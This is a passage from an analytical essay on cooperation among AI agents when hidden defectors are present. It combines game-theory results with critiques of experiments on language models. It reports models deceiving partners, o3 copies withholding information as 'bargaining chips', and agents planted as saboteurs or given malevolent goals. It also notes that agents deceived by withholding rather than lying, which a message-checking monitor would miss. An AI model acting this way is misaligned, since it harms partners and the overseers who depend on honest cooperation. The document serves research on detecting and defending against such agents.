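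Pairwise dominance is a strong condition, and a task can be designed to avoid it. In the original Stag Hunt, hunting hare is pairwise dominant because a single hare hunter leaves the stag hunters with nothing. If the hunt needs only 80% of the players, stag hunters can earn more than hare hunters, and the theorem no longer applies. If each of 1,000 players had a 10% chance of defecting, such a hunt would almost never have too few stag hunters.

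Dividing the population can also protect cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier version of this work, note that communities may split into smaller groups, giving up some gains from trade. If each of 1,024 agents has a 1% chance of being a committed defector and they form 128 groups of eight, about 118 groups will contain no committed defectors. Contagion then spoils cooperation in about ten groups instead of the whole market, but each agent has only seven possible partners.

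The collapse of cooperation can also benefit outsiders. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their method to firms that try to keep prices high by limiting output. In this setting, a commitment type may be a firm that doesn't know about the cartel. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit falls to zero.

### When players know whom they face

If agents recognise a partner before they act, each can remember which agents have betrayed it and stop cooperating only with those. A committed defector then exploits each honest agent once, and honest agents go on cooperating with each other. But the threat of losing a partner's cooperation is weak if the same pair seldom meets. With the payoffs above, a betrayal gains 2 now and loses 2 at every later meeting with that partner. If agents pair up at random and a payoff one round later is worth δ times the same payoff now, the threat deters betrayal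 only if δ is at least (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of agents. That minimum is 83% for six agents and 99.9% for 1,024.

Agents can do better by warning each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, study players who can recognize each other and play often but rarely meet the same partner. Without messages, cooperation disappears in large populations. Each choice to cooperate or defect conveys only one bit, so spreading useful information about N individuals takes a number of rounds proportional to N, and punishment comes too late to matter. If partners can talk before they play, they can exchange blacklists, and the information reaches nearly everyone in a number of rounds proportional to log N. The simplest blacklist strategy is only an approximate equilibrium because it fails in the unlikely case that much of the population is bad. A more complicated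 version is an exact equilibrium. A hidden defector could also put honest agents on its blacklist.

Recognition helps less when a contribution benefits everyone, including those who gave nothing. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) let each player choose whether to work for the common good and how much money to send to any other player. A small part of each transfer is lost, and commitment types neither work nor send money.

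If 90 of 100 agents contribute, and each contribution costs the contributor 1 and is worth 3 in total to the others, a contributor earns about 1.7, a non-contributor 2.7, and the average agent 1.8. The honest agents could reward contributors, but the money has to come from within the group, so the average can't rise above 1.8. An agent that neither contributes nor pays for rewards still earns 2.7. A reward may persuade an agent to contribute, but somebody has to pay for it, and agents are as tempted to refuse to pay as they are to refuse to contribute. A compulsory fine of 1.5 would leave a non-contributor with 1.2, which is less than a contributor earns.

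The negative result requires the commitment action to be *population dominant*, meaning that a player who takes it always earns more than the population average, by at least a fixed amount c times the share of players taking other actions. If commitment types take such an action and the distribution of their number is smooth, the average payoff approaches what it would be if everyone took it. So a penalty helps only if it can push a defector's payoff below the average.

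One of their examples shows how this depends on who benefits. Suppose that helping a partner costs C, gives the partner B, and gives every other agent X. Always refusing to help is population dominant exactly when X > (B − C)/2. If help costs 1 and is worth 3 to the partner, the threshold is 1. When X is above the threshold, a refuser gains so much from help between other agents that denying it direct help does not punish it enough. When X is below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which all rational players always help, if they are patient enough and see every action.

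Rewards can sustain work if they come from a reliable source. Rational agents work and are paid for it when there is a single principal rich enough to pay every worker, or several principals that everybody knows to be rational. If there are many principals and each might be a type that never pays, payment and work both disappear as the population grows. A platform that guarantees payment therefore differs from one that only lets agents tip each other.

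### What a short record can sustain

Heller and Mohlin reach a more hopeful result in a model where agents never expect to meet the same partner twice. Before each game, an agent sees a few randomly chosen actions that its partner took against others. A very small share of the population are commitment types. Whether these observations can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An agent that sometimes defects therefore prefers to do so against partners with clean records, because they are the most likely to cooperate. Partners with bad records then go unpunished, and the only stable outcome is that everyone defects, however many past actions agents see. This result assumes that agents respond only to a partner's record, not to their own history or the date. Without that assumption,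 Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

Now suppose a cooperator whose partner defects loses 2 instead of earning 0. Defecting rather than cooperating then gains an agent 3 against a defector but only 2 against a cooperator, so agents have a good reason to defect against partners with bad records. If agents see at least two of a partner's past actions, they can sustain cooperation by cooperating when the sample contains no defections and defecting when it contains two or more. When it contains exactly one defection, some agents defect and others cooperate.

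This mixed response deters occasional defection without letting defections spread. An agent that defected only now and then would face almost no penalty if nobody reacted to a single defection, because few partners would see two. But several later partners may see each defection, so defections would spread if everybody reacted. The formula in *Observations on Cooperation* implies that, with two observations and the payoffs just given, between 20% and 30% of agents should react to a single defection. Each isolated defection then causes about 0.4 to 0.6 further ones, so the chain dies out.

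More information about past behavior can make cooperation harder to sustain. If agents see what both sides did in a partner's earlier games, they can sustain cooperation only when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is less than half of what the victim loses. The original payoffs don't meet this condition, because the gain is 2 and half the victim's loss is 1.5. But if the record shows only how an agent treated partners that cooperated, agents can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because they can refuse to cooperate with a defector without damaging their own record. A reputation system for agents might therefore work better if it didn't record retaliation against known defectors.

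These results show only that cooperation is possible, and universal defection is also an equilibrium in all of these games. Heller and Mohlin also let the share of commitment types shrink towards zero, and their agents weight future payoffs the same as present ones. Agents can't falsify the record, although hidden defectors would want to.

### How well AI agents fit the models

An agent that exists for one task may have no future payoffs to protect, but its operator may. Patience therefore matters only if the operator suffers later for what the agent does now. The negative theorems do not require patience, but contagion, pairwise retaliation and fines all need it to some degree.

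Whether software agents are anonymous depends on the marketplace. A signed log doesn't solve the problem if agents can't read it before choosing how to treat a partner. But even a name that nobody can verify may be useful. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows that sufficiently patient strangers can sustain cooperation if each can announce a name before every transaction. The trials described later test how AI agents respond to identity checks and sanctions.

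The assumption of equilibrium play is more doubtful. The theorems concern players that would defect whenever doing so earned them more, and a language model trained to be helpful may keep cooperating even then. Defectors would then do most of their harm directly, and little by causing other agents to stop cooperating. People don't follow the theory closely either, and Heller and Mohlin cite experiments in which subjects' behaviour did not match contagion strategies. Selection could still push AI agents towards the predicted behaviour if operators replace those that earn less, because defectors always earn more in the prisoner's dilemma.

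Copies of one model fit the theory badly for a different reason. Suppose 1,000 agents are ten sets of 100 copies, and each set is either all honest or all bad. The number of bad agents is then always a multiple of 100, so if a single honest agent starts defecting, the count becomes 101 or 301, for example, and the change is obvious. The smoothness condition therefore fails, but it holds again if each copy can also go bad independently, for instance because attackers take over a few. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their condition allows a common cause to affect all the players, provided that the players' types are otherwise independent and each player could still be either type. The proof also considers one player changing its behaviour while the others do not. But a copy that finds a reason to defect should expect the other copies to find it too, and the effect of a hundred simultaneous defections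 is not negligible.

A commitment type in these models is also cruder than a hidden defector. It always defects, and when players are anonymous it escapes punishment only because nobody recognises it. In the equilibrium that Sugaya and Wolitzky construct for identified players, each rational player begins by taking an action that no commitment type would take, and the others then trust that player. A hidden defector that mimics rational players would pass this test. Adding such mimics does not weaken the negative result, because that result holds whenever each player has some independent chance of being committed to the population dominant action, whatever other types exist.

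These results don't rule out cooperation in a small team of known agents. For six agents with a 10% chance of defection each, the formula for anonymous players sets no limit on cooperation. If the team knows that it contains exactly one saboteur, the smoothness condition also fails. Team members can recognise each other, so they can refuse to work with whoever has betrayed them, and this takes far less patience than it would in a large market. Their difficulty is working out which member caused a bad result, which the theorems for large populations don't address.

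## Controlled games in which one agent deceives the others

Game theory can show when an agent should stop cooperating, but a language model may not act accordingly. To see how language models respond to deception, El Mir and colleagues had them play the four-player Stag Hunt described earlier with a scripted liar as one of the players. A player gets 10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for a failed stag hunt.

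Each trial lasted five rounds. In each round, every agent broadcast one word and then chose stag or hare. Agents could see all earlier words, choices and payoffs. The four agents were different language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. To create a deceiver, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen model at the start of a trial with a script that always said "stag" and always hunted hare. They ran 20 trials with one such deceiver, 20 with two, 20 with none, and 20 with a milder deceiver that always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. They instructed each honest agent to maximise its own score and did not mention that any agent might lie.

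The table gives the share of honest agents that hunted stag in each round.

| Deceivers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues also report that all four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds without a deceiver and in none with a deceiver that always hunted hare. The second figure had to be zero because the deceiver never hunted stag, so the honest agents' own choices are more informative. Over the five rounds, they hunted stag 89% of the time without a deceiver and 50% of the time with one. Their payoffs with the deceiver provide no further information, because an honest agent playing with a constant hare hunter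 earns 3 points when it hunts hare and 0 when it hunts stag. A stag rate of 50% therefore gives an average of 1.5 points, which is the figure the researchers report.

The deceiver was hidden only in round 1, when the honest agents had seen only friendly words and nearly all of them believed them. From round 2, they could see in the history who had promised stag and hunted hare. The fall from 98% to 43% therefore measures how agents respond to a defector they can identify. None of the trials warned agents that a defector might be present, so they did not test how agents behave when they only suspect one.

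### Models that stop and models that carry on

The 43% is an average over models that behaved in opposite ways. El Mir and colleagues call a model "defection-prone" if, in more than half of its trials as an honest agent, it hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal, and "cooperation-persistent" otherwise. Mixtral did so in all 13 of its trials and DeepSeek in all 19, but Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. If Mixtral and DeepSeek had always switched to hare and Qwen and Llama never had, 47% of honest agents would have hunted stag after round 1. This is close to the actual 43%, so the average depends mostly on which models were in the group.

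Mixtral and DeepSeek, which stopped hunting stag, earned an average of 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama, which persisted, earned 0.45. An agent that trusts once and then hunts hare for four rounds averages 2.4, so Mixtral and DeepSeek did about as well as they could after believing the first promise. Qwen and Llama's average means that they hunted stag about 85% of the time, giving up 3 points each time.

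El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax", meaning that more prosocial models do worse against an adversary, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether safety training causes it. Whether persisting was prosocial here is also doubtful, since hunting stag with an agent that is certain to hunt hare helps nobody. The models' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, poor inference rather than generosity, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined a model's choice. Mixtral mentioned betrayal in roughly nine out of ten passages, while Qwen and Llama did so in about one in five and wrote mostly about coordination. In the last round of one trial, Qwen noted that another agent had repeatedly hunted hare, but took its repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

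The division is also less stable than the labels suggest. The researchers repeated the trials in groups of four with two other line-ups, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o counted as defection-prone in both, and it switched permanently in all 27 of its trials as an honest agent. In groups of five and six it switched in only 10 of 27 and counted as cooperation-persistent. A difference in counting may explain part of the change, because the total for groups of four includes 12 trials in which GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. Without those trials, the total would be 15 of 27, still a majority. Qwen is the only model that counted as persistent in all three line-ups, but in the one with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet it switched in 7 of 15 trials, and one more would have put it in the other class. The other three models in that line-up all stopped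 cooperating quickly, so Qwen probably saw more hare hunting than usual. How long a model keeps cooperating seems to depend on the other models in its group as well as on the model itself.

GPT-4o's early defections come closest in these trials to distrust without cause. In one case, all the players had promised to choose stag, but GPT-4o reasoned that differences in capitalisation might indicate uncertainty and chose the safe 3 points.

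*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a partly similar divide in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. Models played 30 rounds against opponents that chose each move at random, with odds that depended on both players' moves in the previous round. The researchers could set these odds to make an opponent generous or an extortioner that exploits its partner's cooperation. An extortioner resembles a hidden defector more closely than a constant hare hunter does, because it sometimes cooperates. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate and remained easy to exploit. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate payoffs, which undermined cooperation that could have lasted. Several of these reasoning models became more willing to reciprocate after a brief reminder to maximise the total over all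 rounds, which suggests they could reciprocate but had not been looking beyond the current round. The tests used small open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### When stopping helps and when it hurts

Stopping was the right response to a deceiver that always hunted hare. The half-time deceiver is a harder case, but the published averages allow a rough comparison of the two. The table uses the measures from the first section, in points per round for the whole group. The researchers did not run W₁, so the estimates here assume that the honest agents would have hunted stag as often as they did in the trials without a deceiver, individually in 89% of rounds and all together in 77%.

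| | Always hunts hare | Hunts hare half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No deceiver (W₀) | 32 | 32 |
| Deceiver, others unchanged (W₁, estimated) | 4 | 18 |
| Deceiver, others respond (W₂) | 7.5 | 10 |
| Direct damage | 28 | 14 |
| Induced withdrawal | −3.5 | 8 |

Withdrawal saved the group a few points against the constant hare hunter, but it accounted for more than a third of the total loss against the half-time deceiver. In that second case, the three honest agents would have earned an average of 5 points each per round if they had ignored every betrayal and always hunted stag, and 3 if they had hunted hare from the start. They earned 2.37 because some gave up on stag while others kept hunting it, so the hunt usually failed even when the deceiver joined it.

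No single agent could have repaired this. By round 3, every agent, including the deceiver, was hunting stag about half the time. If they chose independently, the chance that all three of an agent's companions would hunt stag was about one in eight, far below the 30% at which stag becomes the better choice. An agent that calculated correctly would therefore have hunted hare, which would have made the others' prospects even worse.

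The half-time deceiver averaged 2.64 points, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% advantage over the honest agents. But with margins of error of 0.8 and 0.7 points, 20 trials can't establish that it did better. It certainly did worse than agents in groups without a deceiver, who earned 8 points a round. An agent that wanted points would not deceive in this game, so the scripted agent is best seen as a saboteur.

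### Withdrawal with no deceiver present

In another set of trials, El Mir and colleagues removed the deceiver and restricted who could read whose messages. In a "ring", each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a "star", one agent at the hub saw every message and the others saw only the hub's. Only some groups received an explanation of what they could and couldn't see. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

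| Who could read whose words | Agents told about visibility | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that missing information does little harm by itself, and that cooperation fails because agents start to worry about what the hidden players intend. They warn that developers may undermine coordination by disclosing a system's communication structure to its agents.

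The top row shows a problem with this comparison. Leaving out the explanation should make no difference when everyone reads everything, because no information is missing. Yet the agents that got no explanation cooperated in every round, compared with 77% of rounds in the original trials without a deceiver. Their instructions also did not mention that there were four players. The researchers had some reason to remove the number, since an agent that knows there are four players could count the words and notice that one is missing. But removing it evidently made agents more cooperative on its own, perhaps because a requirement that "all players" hunt stag seems easier to meet than one that names four. Some of the gap between 5% and 100% in the ring is therefore not due to hidden messages.

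The fairer comparison is among the groups that received an explanation, because all of them knew the number of players. Among these groups, cooperation fell from 70% when everyone read everything to 5% in the ring and 0% in the star. The other column shows that hiding words without telling the agents had little effect. Together, these results partly support the authors' explanation. However, the researchers also told the agents in the explanation groups to consider what unseen players might have said, and then asked them, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The question has little effect when no player's words are hidden, but it is very likely to encourage distrust in the ring and the star. A trial that states the restriction without asking the question could show how much the restriction matters.

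Either way, honest agents withdrew even though there was no defector. Their caution alone cut their average payoff in the ring from 7.6 points a round to 2.4. Mixtral and DeepSeek, which had stopped cooperating after a betrayal, also withdrew the most here. They hunted stag in the ring only 7% and 8% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen and 67% for Llama.

El Mir and colleagues also put a deceiver into the star and claim that deception and restricted visibility multiply each other's effects. Cooperation was already low without a deceiver, with agents that knew about the restriction hunting stag 24% of the time. With a deceiver at the hub, honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time, which fits the claim. With a deceiver in an outer position, they hunted stag 28% of the time, so the deceiver made no measurable difference there.

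### A fishery that collapses while everyone behaves

The Stag Hunt starts afresh each round, so damage can't build up as it does in a shared fishery. Suppose the lake from the first section now holds 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and the remaining stock still doubles after each round. If four agents take 10 tonnes each, they leave 60, which grows back to 100, so they can go on indefinitely. If one of them takes 25 instead, the total catch rises to 55, and the first four rounds start with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tonnes. In round 4 the agents try to take 55 tonnes but find only 30, and taking those empties the lake.

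The three honest agents did not change their behavior. They did not lose trust, retaliate or protect themselves, so the deceptive agent directly caused the entire loss. An observer who saw only that the lake was empty after four rounds might easily have blamed a breakdown of cooperation.

The honest agents could also have responded once they saw the stock fall. The table compares the catch in tonnes over twelve rounds under different responses, assuming that when the stock runs short, agents divide it in proportion to how much each tries to catch.

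| | Total catch | Each honest agent | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defector | 480 | 120 | – |
| Honest agents keep taking 10 | 195 | 35.5 | 88.6 |
| Honest agents take 25 from round 2 | 145 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| Honest agents take 5 in round 2, then 8 | 585 | 95 | 300 |

The direct damage is 480 − 195, or 285 tonnes. If the honest agents panic and take what they can, they add 50 tonnes to the loss. If they cut back, they save the lake, and the group catches more than it did without a defector, because four agents taking 10 tonnes each had been catching less than the lake could sustain. But the defector then takes more than three times as much as anyone else. Restraint by the honest agents protects the total catch but rewards the agent that caused the problem, so it would be a poor rule to announce in advance.

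If catches are secret and only the stock is public, the honest agents can infer from the fall from 100 to 90 that the group took 15 tonnes more than agreed, but not who took them. A more careful defector could take 20 tonnes every round without being noticed, because 50 tonnes would be left and the stock would return to 100. This would not harm the others unless they wanted to catch more than their 10 tonnes each. The extra catch is undetectable and harmless only because the agreed catch is below the most the lake can sustain. If each agent had been taking that maximum, 12.5 tonnes, any extra catch would reduce the stock.

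Researchers have tested language models in a similar setting with GovSim, the simulation used in the 2024 commons tests mentioned in the first section. They put one uncooperative agent in a group of four and recorded how many rounds the resource lasted, up to twelve.

| Model | Rounds with all agents cooperative | Rounds with one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
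| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The comparison is clear for the two GPT models, whose groups always preserved the resource when no agent misbehaved. The results for the other models are harder to interpret because their groups often failed even without a saboteur. Groups of cooperative Llama-3.3-70B agents preserved the resource for all twelve rounds in only one run in five, and Mistral-7B agents exhausted it in the first round whether or not a saboteur was present.

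The averages also combine six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including threats, panic buying and open greed. The researchers told the greedy agent not to hide its intentions, so it was not really a hidden defector. An agent that lied about its plans was closer to one, and groups with a liar lasted longer than groups with an openly greedy agent. Lying may have limited how much the agent could take, much as evading detection limited the spoofing traders described earlier. The language models that the researchers used as a defence detected some kinds of bad behaviour but largely missed others.

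Survival time can't show how much of the damage came from honest agents' reactions. It could fall from twelve rounds to five or six without any loss of trust, since in the worked example an agent that took 25 tonnes emptied the lake in four rounds while everyone else behaved as before.

### Agents that withhold free help

The weak cooperative baselines in GovSim might reflect poor planning, since managing a fishery requires some arithmetic. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed nearly all such difficulty. They gave ten copies of the same model 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which required four pieces of information initially scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held what. An agent could send a piece at no cost and keep its own copy, and its earnings depended only on the tasks it submitted. The researchers told all the agents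 to cooperate and to maximise the system's total revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Ten simple programs following this policy finished about 204 tasks. To find out why language models did worse, Yadav and colleagues ran some trials in which software made all the requests and the models decided only whether to answer, and others in which software answered every request and the models did the rest. The table shows results as a percentage of the best policy's result.

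| Model | Ordinary trials | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the maximum output in ordinary trials, but 95% when it was guaranteed answers to its requests. So it could do the work, but other copies of itself did not send the information it needed. In the agents' private notes, 39% of o3's entries included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans. When the researchers paid the sender a tenth of a task's value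 for each piece of information it shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum.

The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is mixed. In ordinary trials it answered 95% of the requests it received, which is hard to reconcile with a reluctance to share. But when software made the requests, its output fell from 50% to 17%. If the automatic requests had merely replaced the model's own, a willing sharer should have done at least as well as before. The software sent requests to the holders of every missing piece in every round, and this volume may have overwhelmed the agents or changed their behavior. GPT-5-mini's output also fell by half. The automated trials therefore don't isolate willingness to help as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues claim. The case for deliberate withholding is strongest for o3, where the private notes and the response to payment support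 it.

Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation between these results and the models' general capability. They tested only eight models, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini shows only that greater capability doesn't guarantee more cooperation, not that the two are unrelated.

All ten agents in each group had the same instructions, and none had a harmful objective. Another agent waiting for information from an o3 agent might still conclude that somebody had sabotaged the project. Experiments that measure sharing therefore need a comparison group without a saboteur as much as fishery experiments do.

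### What behaviour in a small game can mean

Cooperative behaviour can be as misleading as uncooperative behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that an agent may appear cooperative because it is too poor a strategist to pursue its own goal effectively. Developers who take this as evidence of safety could find a more capable successor less cooperative. Qwen's persistence in the Stag Hunt may be an example, since it was told to maximise its own score but kept choosing an action that was bound to earn nothing.

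The same essay lists broader doubts about experiments with textbook games. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same, as happened with the agents that weren't told the number of players. Well-known games also appear in the text that models learn from. El Mir and colleagues told their agents that they were playing a Stag Hunt, so a model might have repeated what it had read about the game instead of responding to the other players. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, and few real tasks resemble a Stag Hunt. But more realistic scenarios make it harder to tell an uncooperative agent from one that reasons badly.

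These doubts affect some results more than others. An absolute figure, such as 98% trust in the first round, may be a poor guide to how a procurement agent would behave. A difference between two conditions with the same wording is more reliable, because familiarity with the game should affect both. The fall in cooperation after a betrayal is therefore more credible than the level before it, though a model could also have learned from textbooks how players react to betrayal. The Stag Hunt results may also be out of date, because all the models tested except Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from 2024, and newer models may be better at noticing exploitation and quicker to withdraw.

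The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes that researchers measure properties of agents across many tasks. Several of these properties are relevant to hidden defectors, including how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, what it assumes about unfamiliar agents, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could then use simulated games to check whether these measurements predict how a group behaves. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, separately testing whether Qwen can identify a liar from a record of moves would help show whether it kept cooperating because it trusted the liar or despite recognizing the deception.

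Simple games also limit how an agent can deceive. The Stag Hunt script had to broadcast a word every round, so it could deceive only by making a false promise. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 agents more freedom. The agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could write what they liked or stay silent. They had no instructions about deception or strategy. Even when all the agents had aligned goals, about 29% of their messages were deceptive. As resources ran out, false claims became two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones.

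In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive message and simply withheld information. A monitor that checks messages for lies would have missed this. Even the lies it did find might have pointed to the wrong conclusion, because only 22% of messages from agents with competing goals were deceptive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has competing goals, and then catches it in a lie. If the rates in these games apply, the observer should lower that estimate to about 8%.

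Shi and colleagues found that agents with competing goals stood out more because they talked less and hoarded resources. But an honest agent trying to protect itself may do the same.

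## Tests of whether agents can tell what others want

An honest agent that knows which partner to guard against can protect itself while still cooperating with the others. This may take three separate abilities. Suppose the supplier's agent from the first section promises parts in nine days. The carrier's agent might notice that the promise is false, because the factory's queue is twelve days long. After several such promises, it might conclude that the supplier's agent is unreliable. It might also work out that the supplier's agent wants a late start and a sale of emergency stock.

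The right response depends on how much the carrier's agent can work out about the other agent. A single false promise needs only a correction. If a software fault makes a supplier's quotes three days too short, its partners can add three days to each quote. But a saboteur would notice the adjustment and find another way to cause a delay, so its partners need to know its aim to predict what it will do next. Many tests measure whether an agent can catch lies or liars, but few measure whether it can tell what a liar wants.

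### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude models notice lies by comparing sources. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, like which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts provide all its information. They report on overlapping parts of the world, such as the speed of a route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter for the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable.

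Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, while "learn who lies" ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on road A and 50 km/h on road B. Two honest scouts report 60 for road A, and the liar reports 15. "Trust everyone" averages these to 45 and wrongly takes road B. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's report, takes road A, and keeps ignoring that scout in later decisions.

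As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. If each decision was between two equally likely routes, guessing would score 0.5, so the Sonnet models ended up only a little better than chance. Newer models generally closed more of the performance gap between trusting everyone and knowing from the start who the liar was.

Even a perfect reasoner would need time to find the liar. If the scout lies in 30% of decisions, and two other scouts cover the same fact half the time, the chance of exposing the liar is 15% per decision. This takes about seven decisions on average, and in about one in seven runs of twelve decisions, the liar is never exposed. If the scout lies in only 10% of decisions, it escapes exposure in more than half of such runs, though it also does less harm.

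A listener can also do well in this test without identifying the liar, by always taking the median of the reports. If three honest scouts report 60, 61 and 59 and the liar reports 15, the average is about 49 but the median is 59.5. Mythos 5's high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that it knew who was lying. It also doesn't show that Mythos 5 could infer a liar's aim, because the scripted scout had none.

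The test is also easy, because only one of the four sources lies. If two liars agreed on a story that contradicted an honest scout, a listener that ignored any source contradicted by two others would discard the scout. A harder test would use dozens of sources and gradually increase the share that coordinate their lies. Accuracy would probably stay high at first, then drop sharply once the liars outnumbered the honest sources on most questions.

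Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". The scout test alone can't establish this, because no listener received a warning. If a warning had raised the Sonnet models' scores to 0.85, their problem would have been misplaced trust, but if it had made no difference, they were probably bad at comparing reports. General warnings could also lead agents to discount useful information, since agents in Anthropic's separate hidden-profile experiment often failed by giving too little weight to facts that only one of them knew.

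### A teammate with a different goal

An agent's objective can be harder to detect than its lies. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Even More Deception* using Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly Werewolves. The other six, the Village team, are four ordinary Villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player each night. Every night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill. By day, the survivors debate and then vote in secret on whom to exile. The Village wins if it exiles both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half the survivors.

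The researchers secretly changed one player's goal to either only staying alive, whichever team won (self-interested), or making its own team lose (malevolent). The other players knew that there were two Werewolves but had no reason to expect that a player's goal had been changed. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

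When all players had normal goals, the Village won about 71% of games. A malevolent player on the Village team significantly reduced this rate in every role and with every model. A malevolent Seer did the most harm, lowering the rate by as much as 57 percentage points, because it could invent evidence that the others would believe. Even a malevolent ordinary Villager, with no special power, cut the win rate from 70% to 33% when Qwen played the game.

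A self-interested player on the Village team lowered the win rate by about 14 points on average. The effect was statistically significant in only one of twelve combinations, a Doctor played by Qwen, but the experiment could easily miss a 14-point loss in any single combination. With 30 games, a measured win rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 83%.

Among the self-interested players, Doctors did the most damage, by protecting themselves instead of others. The table shows how often Doctors protected themselves.

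| Doctor's goal | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the Village | 6% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| Stay alive | 38% | 70% | 24% | 33% |
| Make the Village lose | 17% | 60% | 16% | 21% |

Despite this caution, self-interested players did not survive significantly more often. Their behaviour also shows that an agent can harm the group without wanting to. An agent whose goal differs from its team's may even help the team. When a Werewolf cared only about its own survival, the Village's win rate fell to 40% with Gemma and 33% with Qwen, perhaps because a Werewolf can survive only if its team wins.

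To find out whether the changed goals were visible, Fauchard and colleagues converted each player's private reasoning and public statements into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then used an algorithm to group similar vectors. The groups of private reasoning corresponded closely to the players' goals, except that self-interested Werewolves looked much like ordinary ones. The public statements of players with different goals largely overlapped, and how often a player spoke didn't reliably indicate its goal either.

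Malevolent players voted differently, but votes in this game are secret. Other players' votes against them hardly changed, which suggests that nobody became more suspicious. Nearly all of the Village's loss therefore seems to be direct damage, including from the saboteur's misleading advice. The honest players did not withdraw their cooperation, because they had not noticed anything wrong.

The clear separation in private reasoning is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had written each player's goal into its instructions, and players often restated it at the start of their reasoning. An overseer who can read such reasoning can easily identify a player's goal, but a real defector may not write its goal down.

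The Seers' speech also differed slightly. In a separate count of phrases, Seers who wanted to help revealed their role or what they had learned in 53% of their statements, compared with 45% for malevolent Seers and 37% for self-interested ones. A single statement that reveals nothing is thus only about 1.2 times as likely from a malevolent Seer as from a helpful one, which would raise a 10% suspicion that the Seer is malevolent to 11.5%. The other players could use even this clue only if they already knew that the speaker was the Seer.

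Twice a day, the researchers also asked each player whether anyone was a "Rogue" whose goal did not fit its role. Honest players answered that there was none more than 90% of the time. Fauchard and colleagues take this to mean that making players aware of the possibility doesn't help them. But the players couldn't see their answers when they continued the game, so the experiment tested whether they could spot a traitor when asked, not whether a warning would improve their play. The question also told them not to count Werewolves who were playing normally. A malevolent Villager shields Werewolves and accuses innocent players, just as a Werewolf would, so an observer who expects Werewolves has little reason to suspect a different kind of traitor.

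### Other hidden-role games

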